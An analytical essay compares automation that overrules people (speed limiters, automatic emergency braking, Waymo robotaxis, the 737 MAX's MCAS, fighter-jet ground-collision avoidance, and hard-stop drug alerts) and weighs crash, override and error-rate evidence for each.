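A hard limit is easier to justify where the system is very unlikely to get the limit wrong. A bus on a fixed route passes the same signs every day, so its operator can check every limit on the map in advance. Transport for London has fitted limiters to about half its buses. On two routes it studied, the share of time spent speeding in 20 mph zones fell from 14.91% to 0.95% on one and from 17.77% to 3.32% on the other.

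Truck fleets have long used governors that cap speed at the same maximum on every road and cannot be overridden. A governor set to 65 mph does not prevent speeding on a 25 mph street, but it also does not depend on reading signs correctly. Cars could have both a fixed maximum that nobody can override and a local limit that the driver can override. American safety investigators recommended ISA for all new cars after a driver with a history of speeding ran a red light at 103 mph on local streets, in a crash that killed nine people. A fixed maximum of 80 mph would have prevented that speed without a camera or a map, though 80 mph on a local street would still be deadly.

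## Cars that brake or drive by themselves

Forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking use similar cameras and radar to detect that a car is about to hit something. A warning system only alerts the driver, while an automatic braking system usually gives the same warning and then brakes if the driver does not. Manufacturers long sold both as optional extras, so researchers can compare real crashes in cars with a warning, with automatic braking and with neither. The Leeds study of speed limiters, by contrast, had to predict crashes from speeds.

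### Warning against braking

The largest comparison comes from PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and NHTSA. *We could cut rear-enders in half* (Krisher, 2022) reports its results from 12 million police-reported crashes in 13 states. Compared with cars that had neither a warning nor automatic braking, cars with only a warning ran into the vehicle ahead 16% less often, and cars with both did so 49% less often.

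The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, found a smaller gap. *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems* (Cicchino, 2017) counted crashes per insured vehicle year in 22 states between 2010 and 2014. It compared cars that had the optional systems with cars of the same model that did not. It also covered a Volvo system that worked only at speeds up to 19 mph and braked without warning the driver first.

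| System | Fewer rear-end crashes, PARTS | Fewer with injuries, PARTS | Fewer rear-end crashes, Cicchino | Fewer with injuries, Cicchino |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 16% | 19% | 27% | 20% |
| Braking only, up to 19 mph | not studied | not studied | 43% | 45% |
| Warning and braking | 49% | 53% | 50% | 56% |

In the PARTS figures, the reduction in crashes is 67% smaller when a car only warns the driver than when it brakes by itself. In Cicchino's figures it is 46% smaller, and for crashes with injuries it is 64% smaller in both studies. Drivers evidently make more use of collision warnings than of speed warnings, which lost 91% of the possible benefit in the Leeds estimates. But most of the reduction in injury crashes still depends on the car braking for them.

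People who pay extra for safety equipment may be more careful drivers. Cicchino adjusted for driver characteristics and where each car was kept, but that removes only part of the bias. Most of the equipped cars also had adaptive cruise control, which may have prevented some crashes, as IIHS's *Front crash prevention slashes police-reported rear-end crashes* (2016) acknowledges. But most of the Volvos with low-speed automatic braking did not have it, and these Volvos as a group had 43% fewer rear-end crashes, so cruise control probably doesn't explain the advantage of automatic braking.

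PARTS has since repeated the braking estimate on a larger scale. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) covers 98 million vehicles and crashes in 16 states. It does not use mileage. Instead, it counts how often cars hit the vehicle ahead (S) and how often another vehicle hit them from behind (R), on the assumption that automatic braking affects only S. The estimated reduction is

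1 − (S/R with braking) ÷ (S/R without braking).

If cars without automatic braking have 100 crashes of each kind, and cars with it have 51 of the first kind for every 100 of the second, the reduction in the first kind is 49%, which was the overall result. The reduction rose from 46% for model years 2015–2017 to 52% for 2021–2023. A follow-up, PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), puts the reduction at 55% for crashes with moderate or worse injuries.

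These newer studies have no warning-only group, because few recent models have a warning but no automatic braking. The 16% therefore comes from older cars, and warnings may have improved since. PARTS also had data only on whether a car left the factory with a system, not whether it was on at the time of the crash, so the 49% average includes drivers who had switched their braking off.

The effects of lane systems are much smaller. In the injury study, cars that only warned drivers about leaving their lane did not have significantly fewer single-vehicle crashes off the road. Cars that also steered back into the lane had 5.3% fewer of these crashes, and 9.2% fewer with moderate or worse injuries.

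### Why a warning comes too late

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 mph towards a stationary car, and hard braking slows it by 7 metres per second every second. It needs about 13 metres to stop, and at 30 mph it covers that distance in roughly one second. A system that brakes one second before impact can therefore just avoid the crash. If the system sounds a warning at that moment instead, a driver who takes a second and a half to react hits the other car at 30 mph before braking. If the warning comes two seconds before impact, a driver who reacts in one second stops in time, but one who takes a second and a half brakes for only the last 7 metres and hits the other car at about 21 mph.

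Earlier warnings mean more false alarms, because two or three seconds before a possible crash it is often unclear whether there will be one. The driver may already be moving a foot to the brake, or the car ahead may be about to turn off. Drivers learn to ignore warnings that are often false. Automatic braking can wait until a crash is almost certain, so with the same sensors, an enforced output can be right more often than an advisory one.

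This complicates the rule for choosing between them, which assumes that p is the same under both designs. It also changes the meaning of m, because drivers can lose the benefit of a warning by reacting too late as well as by disagreeing with it. Better explanations or more trust would do little for drivers who react too late, because they need more time.

### The contrary result for trucks

In large trucks, warnings seem to work at least as well as automatic braking. IIHS's *Study shows front crash prevention works for large trucks too* (2020) describes Eric Teoh's comparison of trucks from 62 carriers, which had about 2,000 crashes over more than 2 billion miles. Trucks with only a warning had 22% fewer crashes of all kinds than trucks with neither system. Trucks with automatic braking had 12% fewer, although their systems generally include a warning too.

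For rear-end crashes, the only kind these systems are designed to prevent, the figures were 44% and 41%. Rear-end crashes can account for at most 3 of the 10 points between 22% and 12%. The rest must come from other kinds of crash, where neither system should make much difference. That suggests the trucks with braking differed in some other way, such as their routes or drivers, or that the gap is partly chance. The gap is therefore weak evidence that braking makes trucks less safe.

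It is harder to explain why a warning alone did as well as braking in rear-end crashes. IIHS suggests differences in who drives the trucks and how, or in the systems each carrier bought. These drivers were professionals working for fleets in a video-based safety programme, so they may have been more alert and had more reason to respond. They did respond. In the rear-end crashes that still happened, trucks with either system lost more than half their speed between the warning or automatic braking and the impact. If m is already low, enforcement can add little.

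### When the car brakes for nothing

Automatic braking can cause harm when it activates with nothing ahead. Eleven drivers in France have filed a complaint about this "phantom braking", according to The Connexion's *Drivers in France bring legal case over ‘phantom braking’*. One said she was driving her children on a motorway at about 100 km/h when her Ford stopped suddenly and veered towards a barrier. France's market-surveillance authority for vehicles and its transport ministry are investigating. The ministry is considering software defects, badly calibrated sensors and faults in how the parts work together. Manufacturers have disputed the claims.

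So far these are allegations, and some may involve other faults. One complainant described months of trouble with cruise control and warning lights before her Dacia stopped and would not restart, which sounds like a wider fault than a sensor mistaking a shadow for a car. Drivers also find it hard to prove what happened. Another owner said nobody found any record in his car's system of its two emergency stops. The Ford driver's insurer held her responsible for a crash that, if her account is right, resulted from a decision she did not make.

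Automatic braking is nominally a soft stop in many cars, because the driver can cancel it by pressing the accelerator hard or by steering. But a car braking hard from 100 km/h loses about 38 km/h in the first second and a half and stops in four seconds. In that time the driver has to notice the braking, check that the road is clear, and accelerate while alarms are going off. One of the French drivers said he could not steer at all. The correct override rate, c, is therefore probably close to zero. Making cancellation easier would raise c, but it would also let startled drivers cancel braking that would have saved them.

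Drivers have more time to override the system before they set off. The Dacia's owner said she switches emergency braking off every time she uses the car. As with speed assistance, switching it off prevents correct interventions as well as wrong ones.

The main danger of false braking is being hit from behind. On a motorway at 100 km/h, a car following two seconds back can stop about 14 metres short if its driver reacts in a second and a half and brakes equally hard, but a car one second back will hit the one in front. False braking should therefore lead to more cars being hit from behind, and Cicchino's study contains a worrying sign of this. Cars with a warning and automatic braking were hit from behind 20% more often than cars with neither, while cars with only a warning were hit 13% less often.

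Those figures could reverse the main result if an ordinary car is as likely to hit as to be hit. For every 200 rear-end crashes involving cars with neither system, 100 in each role, cars with braking would have 170 (50 hitting and 120 being hit), and cars with only a warning would have 160 (73 hitting and 87 being hit).

Later evidence makes a 20% increase look unlikely. NHTSA reports that PARTS researchers used vehicles' actual mileage to estimate that automatic braking prevents 50% of front-to-rear crashes. The usual method, which divides by the number of times cars are hit from behind, gave 48%. If automatic braking had caused cars to be hit from behind 20% more often, the usual method should have given about 58%. This indirect check suggests that sudden stops, whether justified or not, do not cancel much of the benefit.

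Software updates can also reduce false braking. In 2026, NHTSA closed an investigation into unexpected braking in nearly 695,000 Teslas because reports had fallen sharply after updates. According to OECD's *US Regulators Close Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation After AI Software Updates*, an AI-written summary, the regulator had no reports of crashes or injuries and judged the risk low. The complaints concerned the driver-assistance system Autopilot and related features, so the result does not show whether the French drivers' emergency braking was faulty.

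Another way to contain the harm is to limit the system's authority. Volvo's low-speed system worked only up to 19 mph, so it could not brake at motorway speeds. A hard stop from 19 mph takes just over a second and about 5 metres. The system still reduced crashes into the vehicle ahead by 43%, compared with 50% for more powerful systems. The gap was wider for crashes with injuries, which it reduced by 45% rather than 56%. Its largest effect, a 54% reduction, was on roads with limits of 40 to 45 mph, where traffic lights and queues often slow cars to speeds at which it could act. Other vehicles also ran into the back of these cars 12% less often. Newer versions work at higher speeds.

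### Driverless cars

In a driverless car, nobody inside can overrule the system. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, carries passengers with the driver's seat empty. In unusual situations, its cars can request help from remote staff, who supply information while the system drives. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which a person drives and the machine supplies information. But the system will not request help with a problem it fails to detect.

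Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. They were involved in 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% fewer, or 841 fewer crashes over the whole distance. The reduction was 95% for crashes with serious injuries or deaths and 93% for crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo counted crashes regardless of who was at fault.

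The human crash rate is partly an estimate, because Waymo raised it to account for the about 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74%. Waymo also adjusted the human rate to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

An independent check gave similar results for a shorter distance. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. After removing incidents that a person would probably not have reported to the police, researchers found 68% fewer crashes than for human drivers, and 81% fewer with injuries. The overall reduction was 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the crash rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, though the sample was small. IIHS still relied on mileage data that Waymo provides voluntarily. In *Waymo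 says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), the MIT researcher Bryan Reimer says that Waymo's software keeps changing, so results from older miles may not apply to the current cars.

The 82% also does not cover freeways, where Waymo had its trouble in 2026. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets because it has driven too few freeway miles for a useful comparison.

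According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one Waymo on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The software had failed to recognise the zone, had given more weight to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled all 3,871 vehicles capable of driving on freeways without a driver. According to the filing, all of them had the defect.

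Between 16 and 29 June, Waymo updated every affected car to recognise construction zones better and to slow down when it might be in one. Waymo also gave remote staff more ability to help. On 5 November, three Waymos entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

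California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, the department cited "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. Waymo says the recent incidents caused no injuries or collisions. The company also paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets, but continued to offer more than half a million rides a week on surface streets.

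### Safer on average, wrong all at once

Cars can have a low crash rate and still repeat a serious error, because an average barely reflects rare situations. Over 271.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had about 182 crashes with injuries, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,023 that human drivers would have had. If each of the 13 construction-zone entries in April and May had added a crash with injuries, the reduction would still have been 81%.

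Errors also cluster when cars share software. If seven human drivers approach each of 10,000 differently arranged road closures, and one driver in 1,000 makes a mistake, there will be about 70 mistakes, nearly all at different places. If seven cars from one fleet approach each closure instead, and their software misreads just one layout, there will be only seven mistakes, but all seven cars will drive into the same work site. Real cars arrive at different times and see slightly different scenes, so the clustering is rarely that complete. Still, five entries in one day in Phoenix and seven in the Bay Area fit the pattern. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes another fleet-wide Waymo fault, in which cars might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads.

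A driverless car has no driver to see the cones and turn away, so someone outside the cars has to notice the first entry and stop other cars from following. Because the cars share software, a fix can reach all of them in two weeks, whereas retraining every human driver is impossible. But the November entries came after such an update, so an update may not fully fix the problem.

California's order overrides Waymo's whole fleet. It stops the cars from driving themselves on freeways, where there is the least evidence about their safety, but still allows them on the streets where the evidence is strongest. This is easier to defend than banning the cars entirely or allowing them everywhere because of their average safety record. The restriction will stay until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards on freeways.

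More miles of ordinary driving will not show that. If Waymo's cars pass n varied closures without entering any, their error rate is probably below 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that they enter fewer than one in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 closures without a mistake, on the road or in realistic simulations. The closures need to vary because seven cars passing the same cones would count as little more than one test.

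## Aircraft automation that overrules the pilot

Unlike a driverless car, an airliner has two trained pilots who can overrule its automation, but this did not prevent two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. In both crashes, software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) responded to faulty sensor readings by repeatedly pushing the nose down. American fighter jets carry another system that takes control from the pilot, and it has an excellent record. Both systems follow fixed rules and do not use AI.

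### What MCAS was for

The angle of attack is the angle at which a wing meets the air. If it grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. The MAX has bigger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and farther forward. The FAA (2020), the American aviation regulator, explains that near a stall these engines made the control column easier to pull than the rules allow. MCAS corrected this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted, and airliners rarely approach a stall in that state.

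Pilots can raise or lower the nose by pulling or pushing the column, which moves the elevators, hinged panels on the stabiliser. They can also "trim" the aircraft by moving the whole stabiliser, with an electric switch on the control wheel or by turning a separate wheel by hand. If the stabiliser is far enough out of position, the elevators cannot overcome it.

Boeing originally limited each MCAS movement to 0.6 degrees, out of a possible 4.2 degrees nose-down. After flight tests, it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low speeds. This cut the number of uncorrected movements needed to reach the end of the range from seven to two.

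### Lion Air Flight 610

On 28 October 2018, an engineer in Bali replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high, most likely because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, describes the aircraft's flight out of Jakarta the next morning.

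1. The MAX has two of these sensors and two flight control computers. Only one computer ran MCAS on each flight, and it read only the sensor on its own side. On this flight, it was the left one.
2. As the aircraft took off, the captain's column began to shake, which is a stall warning. The two pilots' speed and altitude displays disagreed. MCAS stayed inactive because the flaps were extended.
3. About two minutes later, the crew retracted the flaps, and MCAS pushed the nose down for about ten seconds.
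4. The captain had the flaps extended again, which disables MCAS, and trimmed the nose up. But the crew knew nothing about MCAS, and they retracted the flaps again two and a half minutes later.
5. MCAS pushed again. The captain interrupted it with his trim switch, but releasing the switch reset MCAS. The sensor still read too high, so about five seconds later it pushed again.
6. MCAS activated 21 times in just over five minutes. The captain kept the aircraft under control by trimming nose-up for about two minutes in total, against a little over a minute and a half of nose-down movement.
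7. He then handed over to the first officer without mentioning the constant trimming. In the last minute, MCAS pushed for more than 20 seconds and the first officer trimmed against it for only ten. The force on the column reached 103 pounds, well over the 75-pound limit in the regulations, but the aircraft kept diving. All 189 people on board died.

### Three ways to stop it

KNKT lists three ways the crew could have stopped MCAS from driving the stabiliser further and further down. They could have left the trim switch alone, since releasing it reset the system, though few pilots would think of that while the nose was dropping. They could have held the switch long enough to undo each push completely, but they would have had to keep doing so. Or they could have flipped the two cutout switches, which turn off electric trim, and trimmed by hand.

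Another crew had used the cutout switches on the same aircraft the night before. The same sensor was faulty, but an off-duty pilot in the cockpit warned them that the aircraft was diving. They still took 3 minutes and 40 seconds, and 12 MCAS activations, to find the solution. When the captain briefly turned electric trim back on, the nose dropped again, so he turned it off for the rest of the flight to Jakarta.

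That successful override left the next crew with no sign that the aircraft had been pushing its own nose down. The captain reported the speed and altitude warnings, but not the column shaking or his use of the cutout switches, which were back in their normal position after landing.

After the crash, the FAA concluded from the earlier flight that an average crew with no prior knowledge could diagnose the problem and fix it with existing procedures. One success with a third pilot in the cockpit was weak evidence for that, especially since the next crew had failed.

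Flight 610's crew had several reasons not to try the switches. The relevant checklist was for a "runaway" stabiliser that moves continuously, whereas MCAS stopped and started, and the captain's trim switch appeared to work. The shaking column may have drowned out the sound of the trim wheel. The displays warned of an airspeed problem, so the first officer spent much of the flight finding and reading the wrong checklist while air traffic control kept giving new headings. An alert that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed would have helped, but it worked only on aircraft with an optional gauge, which Lion Air had not chosen. The manuals did not describe MCAS because Boeing had proposed leaving it out and the FAA had agreed.

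Boeing had also removed the most natural way for pilots to override MCAS. Pulling back on the column normally interrupts electric nose-down trim, but Boeing disabled that cutout whenever MCAS was active because MCAS was meant to act while a pilot was pulling back.

The pilots made mistakes too. KNKT found that they coordinated poorly, and the first officer's training records showed earlier trouble with checklists and aircraft handling. But a safety override has to work even when pilots with weaknesses like these perform badly.

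### Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302

On 7 November 2018, the FAA issued an emergency directive that told pilots how to respond to a false angle-of-attack reading, including by using the cutout switches. Four months later, such a reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX shortly after it left Addis Ababa.

According to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report, this crew did use the cutout switches. By then the stabiliser was well out of position and the aircraft was flying very fast, which makes the trim wheel much harder to turn by hand. The first officer tried it and said it was not working. The crew then seem to have turned electric trim back on. They made two brief nose-up inputs, and five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

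The final Ethiopian report, as quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, attributes the crash to repeated nose-down inputs from MCAS. The US accident investigator, the NTSB (2023), objected that the report paid too little attention to human performance. The crew could probably have done better, for instance by reducing engine power, but that is a weak defense of a design that was safe only if crews performed well.

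### How a single sensor passed the safety assessment

Boeing assumed that pilots would notice an unwanted MCAS movement, respond within about three seconds and correct it with the trim controls. It therefore rated the failure as "major", meaning extra work for the crew or a reduced ability to control the aircraft. A major failure is allowed up to once in 100,000 flight hours. A "hazardous" rating would have lowered the limit to once in 10 million, which generally requires two sensors, and Boeing would have had to analyse in detail how the failure could arise. Because Boeing relied on pilots to override MCAS, the system lacked these safeguards when the override failed.

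The simulator tests did not expose the mistake. They covered a 0.6-degree movement at high speed, but not the full 2.5 degrees at low speed, and they did not simulate a faulty sensor along with all the other alarms it would set off. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations, but judged them no worse than a single one because they expected pilots to correct each one.

Boeing had recorded 25 stall warnings during or shortly after take-off on 737s in 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours, mostly from faulty angle-of-attack sensors. That is about one per 10 million hours. Aviation regulators generally want a failure that destroys an aircraft to happen less than once in a billion hours. To meet that standard, pilots would have to save the aircraft roughly 99 times out of 100 or more. On the two Lion Air flights and the Ethiopian one, they saved it once. Three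 flights are too few for a good estimate of c, the correct override rate, but they make 99% very hard to believe.

MCAS also shows how a reliable sensor can produce unreliable interventions. Suppose genuine near-stalls, in hand-flown airliners with the flaps retracted, happen as often as the sensor fails, once per 10 million hours. Half of all MCAS activations would then be false, even though the sensor is almost always right. In the rule, p would be only 0.5, while a correct activation would bring a small benefit and a false one could kill hundreds of people.

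### What Boeing changed

The FAA grounded the MAX in March 2019 and cleared it to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had made these changes.

| Failure | Change |
|---|---|
| One faulty sensor could trigger MCAS | The computers compare both sensors, and MCAS does not act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| MCAS pushed again each time a pilot released the trim switch | It can act only once until the angle of attack has fallen back to a low value |
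| Repeated pushes could overpower the elevators | MCAS stops while the pilots can still control the nose with the column alone |
| A flight computer could send other false trim commands | The two computers check each other's commands and shut down false ones |
| Crews did not recognise the problem | The sensor-disagreement alert works on every aircraft, and pilots get new checklists and training |

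*Main changes to the 737 MAX, from the FAA.*

Comparing the sensors would have prevented the Lion Air crash, because the 21-degree error was almost four times the new threshold. The comparison would not help if both sensors were wrong in the same way, for instance if ice jammed them at the same angle. MCAS could then still push the nose down, but only once, and the pilots could counter it just by pulling back.

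When the sensors disagree, MCAS switches itself off. The aircraft then lacks the extra column force near a stall, but it remains flyable. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* points out that Boeing had to change little to make a false activation harmless. Boeing could have built MCAS to fail safe in the first place.

### Fighter jets that pull themselves up

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) stops a fighter jet from flying into the ground. It tracks the aircraft's position and motion, predicts the path the aircraft would follow in an automatic recovery, and compares that path with a digital terrain map. If the path is about to touch the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up.

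The automatic system waits until the last moment for the same reason as automatic emergency braking: the later it acts, the more certain it is that the jet would otherwise crash. Suppose a jet is diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres per second, losing 125 metres of height every second. If it can pull up at five times the force of gravity, it needs about 210 metres to level out. The system can therefore wait until 1.7 seconds before impact, plus a small safety margin. A warning to a pilot who takes two seconds to react has to come at 460 metres. Fighter pilots often dive below that height on purpose, so many of those warnings would be false.

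Some pilots cannot respond to a warning. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes an F-16 pilot who lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre. The system detected the coming crash, rolled the aircraft upright and saved him. For an unconscious pilot, m is 1 under any advisory design.

The designers' priorities were, in order, to do no harm, not to impede the pilot and to prevent collisions. Preventing collisions was the system's purpose, but it came last because pilots would not trust a system that kept taking control during low flying, and a needless pull-up in close formation could cause a collision. Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's fighter fleet, therefore says the system should activate only when necessary to avoid the ground.

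The pilot can override Auto GCAS, as Defence Blog notes, but has very little time to decide. A wrong activation usually does much less harm than one from the original MCAS, because it takes the aircraft away from the ground and ends once the recovery is complete. The override is also a risk, because a disoriented pilot who believes the aircraft is level might cancel a pull-up that would have saved it.

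The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. It also says that 75% of F-16 fatalities happen when pilots fly into the ground, and that the system can prevent 98% of these. If both figures are right, the system could prevent nearly three-quarters of all F-16 deaths.

The 98% figure describes what the system can do, not a measured fall in crashes. The laboratory counts saves, but not false activations or crashes the system failed to prevent. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that a test squadron was still checking fixes for problems found in service. The saves are strong evidence that enforcement has a large benefit here, but they don't measure how often the system is wrong.

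### Qantas Flight 72

A computer with several sensors can still act on false data from one of them. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units began sending bursts of wrong values. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) reports that the flight control computers responded two minutes later by pitching the aircraft down. The command lasted less than two seconds, according to FlightGlobal, but it threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers were hurt. A milder pitch-down followed almost three minutes later.

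The other two units were working correctly. The computers filtered out sudden spikes by holding the last good value for 1.2 seconds, but they could treat another spike as real if it arrived just as that period ended. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A330-303 VH-QPA, Tuesday 7 October 2008* records that Airbus designed the software in the early 1990s without fully considering frequent spikes.

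This weakness was much harder to foresee than the MAX's reliance on a single sensor. Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* reports that the weakness caused a pitch-down only once in more than 28 million flight hours on A330s and A340s. The MAX fleet had flown roughly half a million hours when Lion Air Flight 610 crashed. Investigators never found out why the unit sent false data, but Airbus could still redesign the software to reject it.

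### Nominal and usable overrides

A nominal override exists in the design. A usable one works for an ordinary person in the conditions in which the machine fails. To use it, the person must notice that the machine is wrong, identify the right response, carry it out in time and find that it works. The correct override rate is roughly the product of the four probabilities:

c = P(notice) × P(identify) × P(in time) × P(works)

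Each probability assumes the person has managed the earlier steps. If each is 90%, c is only 66%. For c to reach the 99% that MCAS needed, each would have to be about 99.75%.

The crew of Lion Air Flight 610 noticed that something was wrong but did not identify the right response. The Ethiopian crew did identify it, but by the time they tried it, it no longer worked well enough. On the Qantas flight, the pitch-down happened too fast for anyone to prevent the injuries. Better training would mainly have helped the Lion Air crew.

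A design can also make c matter less. The original MCAS had a single input, and each activation could add to the last, so safety depended almost entirely on the pilots. The revised MCAS checks its input and limits its authority, so a slow or confused crew can survive an error. The FAA now requires that, after any foreseeable failure of the MAX's stabiliser system, safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew carry out a procedure. With Auto GCAS, c matters less because the system acts briefly and late, and normally moves the aircraft towards safety.

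Where safety still depends on an override, a manufacturer has to measure how well people use it. Test pilots who know which fault is coming will make the override look more effective than it is. For the revised MAX, Boeing and the FAA also ran simulator sessions with airline pilots of varying experience. A realistic test would give such crews no warning of the fault and would include the shaking control column, the misleading alerts and the radio calls.

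## Drug alerts that clinicians cannot click through

When two hospitals in Philadelphia blocked orders for a dangerous combination of drugs, four patients went without treatment they needed, two of them for three days. This happened even though doctors whose orders are blocked usually have an on-screen message explaining the problem, a pharmacist to phone, and more time than the crew of Lion Air Flight 610, who had minutes to work out what was wrong with their aircraft.

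### How the software checks an order

When a clinician enters an order, prescribing software compares it with the patient's record and a table of fixed rules. A typical rule displays a certain message if someone orders drug B for a patient already taking drug A. *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review by the US government's healthcare research agency (AHRQ), lists other checks, including those for allergies, doses, laboratory results and orders for the wrong patient.

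Many rules take little account of the individual patient. An alert will still appear for someone who has taken two interacting drugs safely for years, with regular blood tests. Hospitals used to build their own systems and adjust the rules to suit their patients. Then the American government began paying hospitals to adopt electronic records if they switched on interaction and allergy checks. Most now use a vendor's rules, which are less tailored. AHRQ found that the share of relevant alerts varied tenfold between systems and was higher when the rules used patient data.

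A clinician can pass a soft stop in a few seconds, usually by choosing a reason from a menu. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of 496 overridden interaction alerts in primary care, clinicians chose "will monitor as recommended" 44% of the time. They chose "other" 20% of the time and rarely explained why. These choices cannot show whether anyone monitored the patient. To pass a hard stop, the clinician has to leave the screen, phone someone and persuade them, often while looking after other patients.

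### How often clinicians override alerts, and how often they are right

The older estimate was that clinicians override 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts, and newer figures are similar. In *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) combined studies of interaction alerts and found an average override rate of 79.8%, with a range of 55.4% to 95.7% across studies.

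Reviewers have to read patients' records to judge whether each of these overrides was mistaken. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues collected, the share of mistaken overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. In the primary care study, reviewers judged 158 of the 496 overrides (32%) mistaken. Some of the patients involved were at risk of seizures or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

Much of the variation comes from the type of alert. The National Academy of Medicine's *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* summarises a study of 157,483 alerts in which reviewers judged 53% of overrides correct overall. They judged 92% correct for allergy alerts and 12% for alerts about patients with poor kidney function.

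We can use these percentages to estimate p and m roughly. Suppose clinicians override 80 of every 100 alerts of each type, and the 20 they accept are all correct.

| Alerts | Overrides that were correct | Alerts that were right (p) | Right alerts overridden (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 53% | 58% | 65% |
| Allergy | 92% | 26% | 24% |
| Kidney function | 12% | 90% | 78% |

The table is only an illustration, because override rates differ between types of alert. But it suggests that a hospital should remove many of its allergy alerts and strengthen its kidney alerts, even if clinicians override both equally often. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* that showing fewer alerts should help if clinicians dismiss every kind at the same high rate, but that making the danger clearer may work better if they misjudge one kind in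 particular. Few hospitals could tell from the published research which problem they have, because only 3 of the 22 systematic reviews they examined reported whether overrides were appropriate.

Mistaken overrides occasionally injure patients. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* cites a study of dose alerts in which drugs injured 5.0 patients per 100 mistaken overrides and 1.3 per 100 correct ones. If the mistaken overrides caused the whole difference, a hospital would have to prevent about 27 of them to avoid one injury. So the average benefit of a right alert, B, is small, and a block may not be worthwhile if it does even moderate harm when it is wrong.

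### Do ordinary alerts help patients?

Two reviews from October 2025 seem to disagree about this. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* found better prescribing in 58 of 69 studies, and better patient outcomes in 7 of the few that measured them. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) found that interaction alerts changed prescribing modestly but did not significantly reduce the harm from interactions.

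The second review is more convincing on interaction alerts. Seven of its eight studies were randomised trials, whereas more than half of the 69 studies in the first compared prescribing before and after a hospital installed the alerts. In those studies, prescribing may have been improving anyway. In the first review, 89% of the non-randomised studies found a benefit for prescribing, compared with 62% of the randomised trials. But Holbrook and colleagues' estimate is compatible with anything from a 44% fall in the odds of harm to a 34% rise, so it does not show that interaction alerts are useless.

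### The Philadelphia trial

If clinicians click through most warnings, an obvious response is to make the warnings impossible to click through. In a randomised trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested this on orders that combined warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole.

Warfarin prevents blood clots, but too much causes bleeding, so doctors adjust the dose using regular blood tests. The antibiotic slows the body's breakdown of warfarin, which can make a safe dose too strong. Managed Healthcare Executive reports that in a study of older patients on warfarin, this antibiotic carried a higher risk of bleeding in the upper gut than other common antibiotics. Strom told Penn Medicine, the university's health system, that this was one of very few interactions that research had shown to matter.

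Some patients still need both drugs. The antibiotic is the best treatment for certain serious infections, and people with HIV may need it to prevent pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection that affects people with weak immune systems. Stopping warfarin could let a clot form. Doctors can often manage the combination by lowering the warfarin dose and testing the patient's blood more often.

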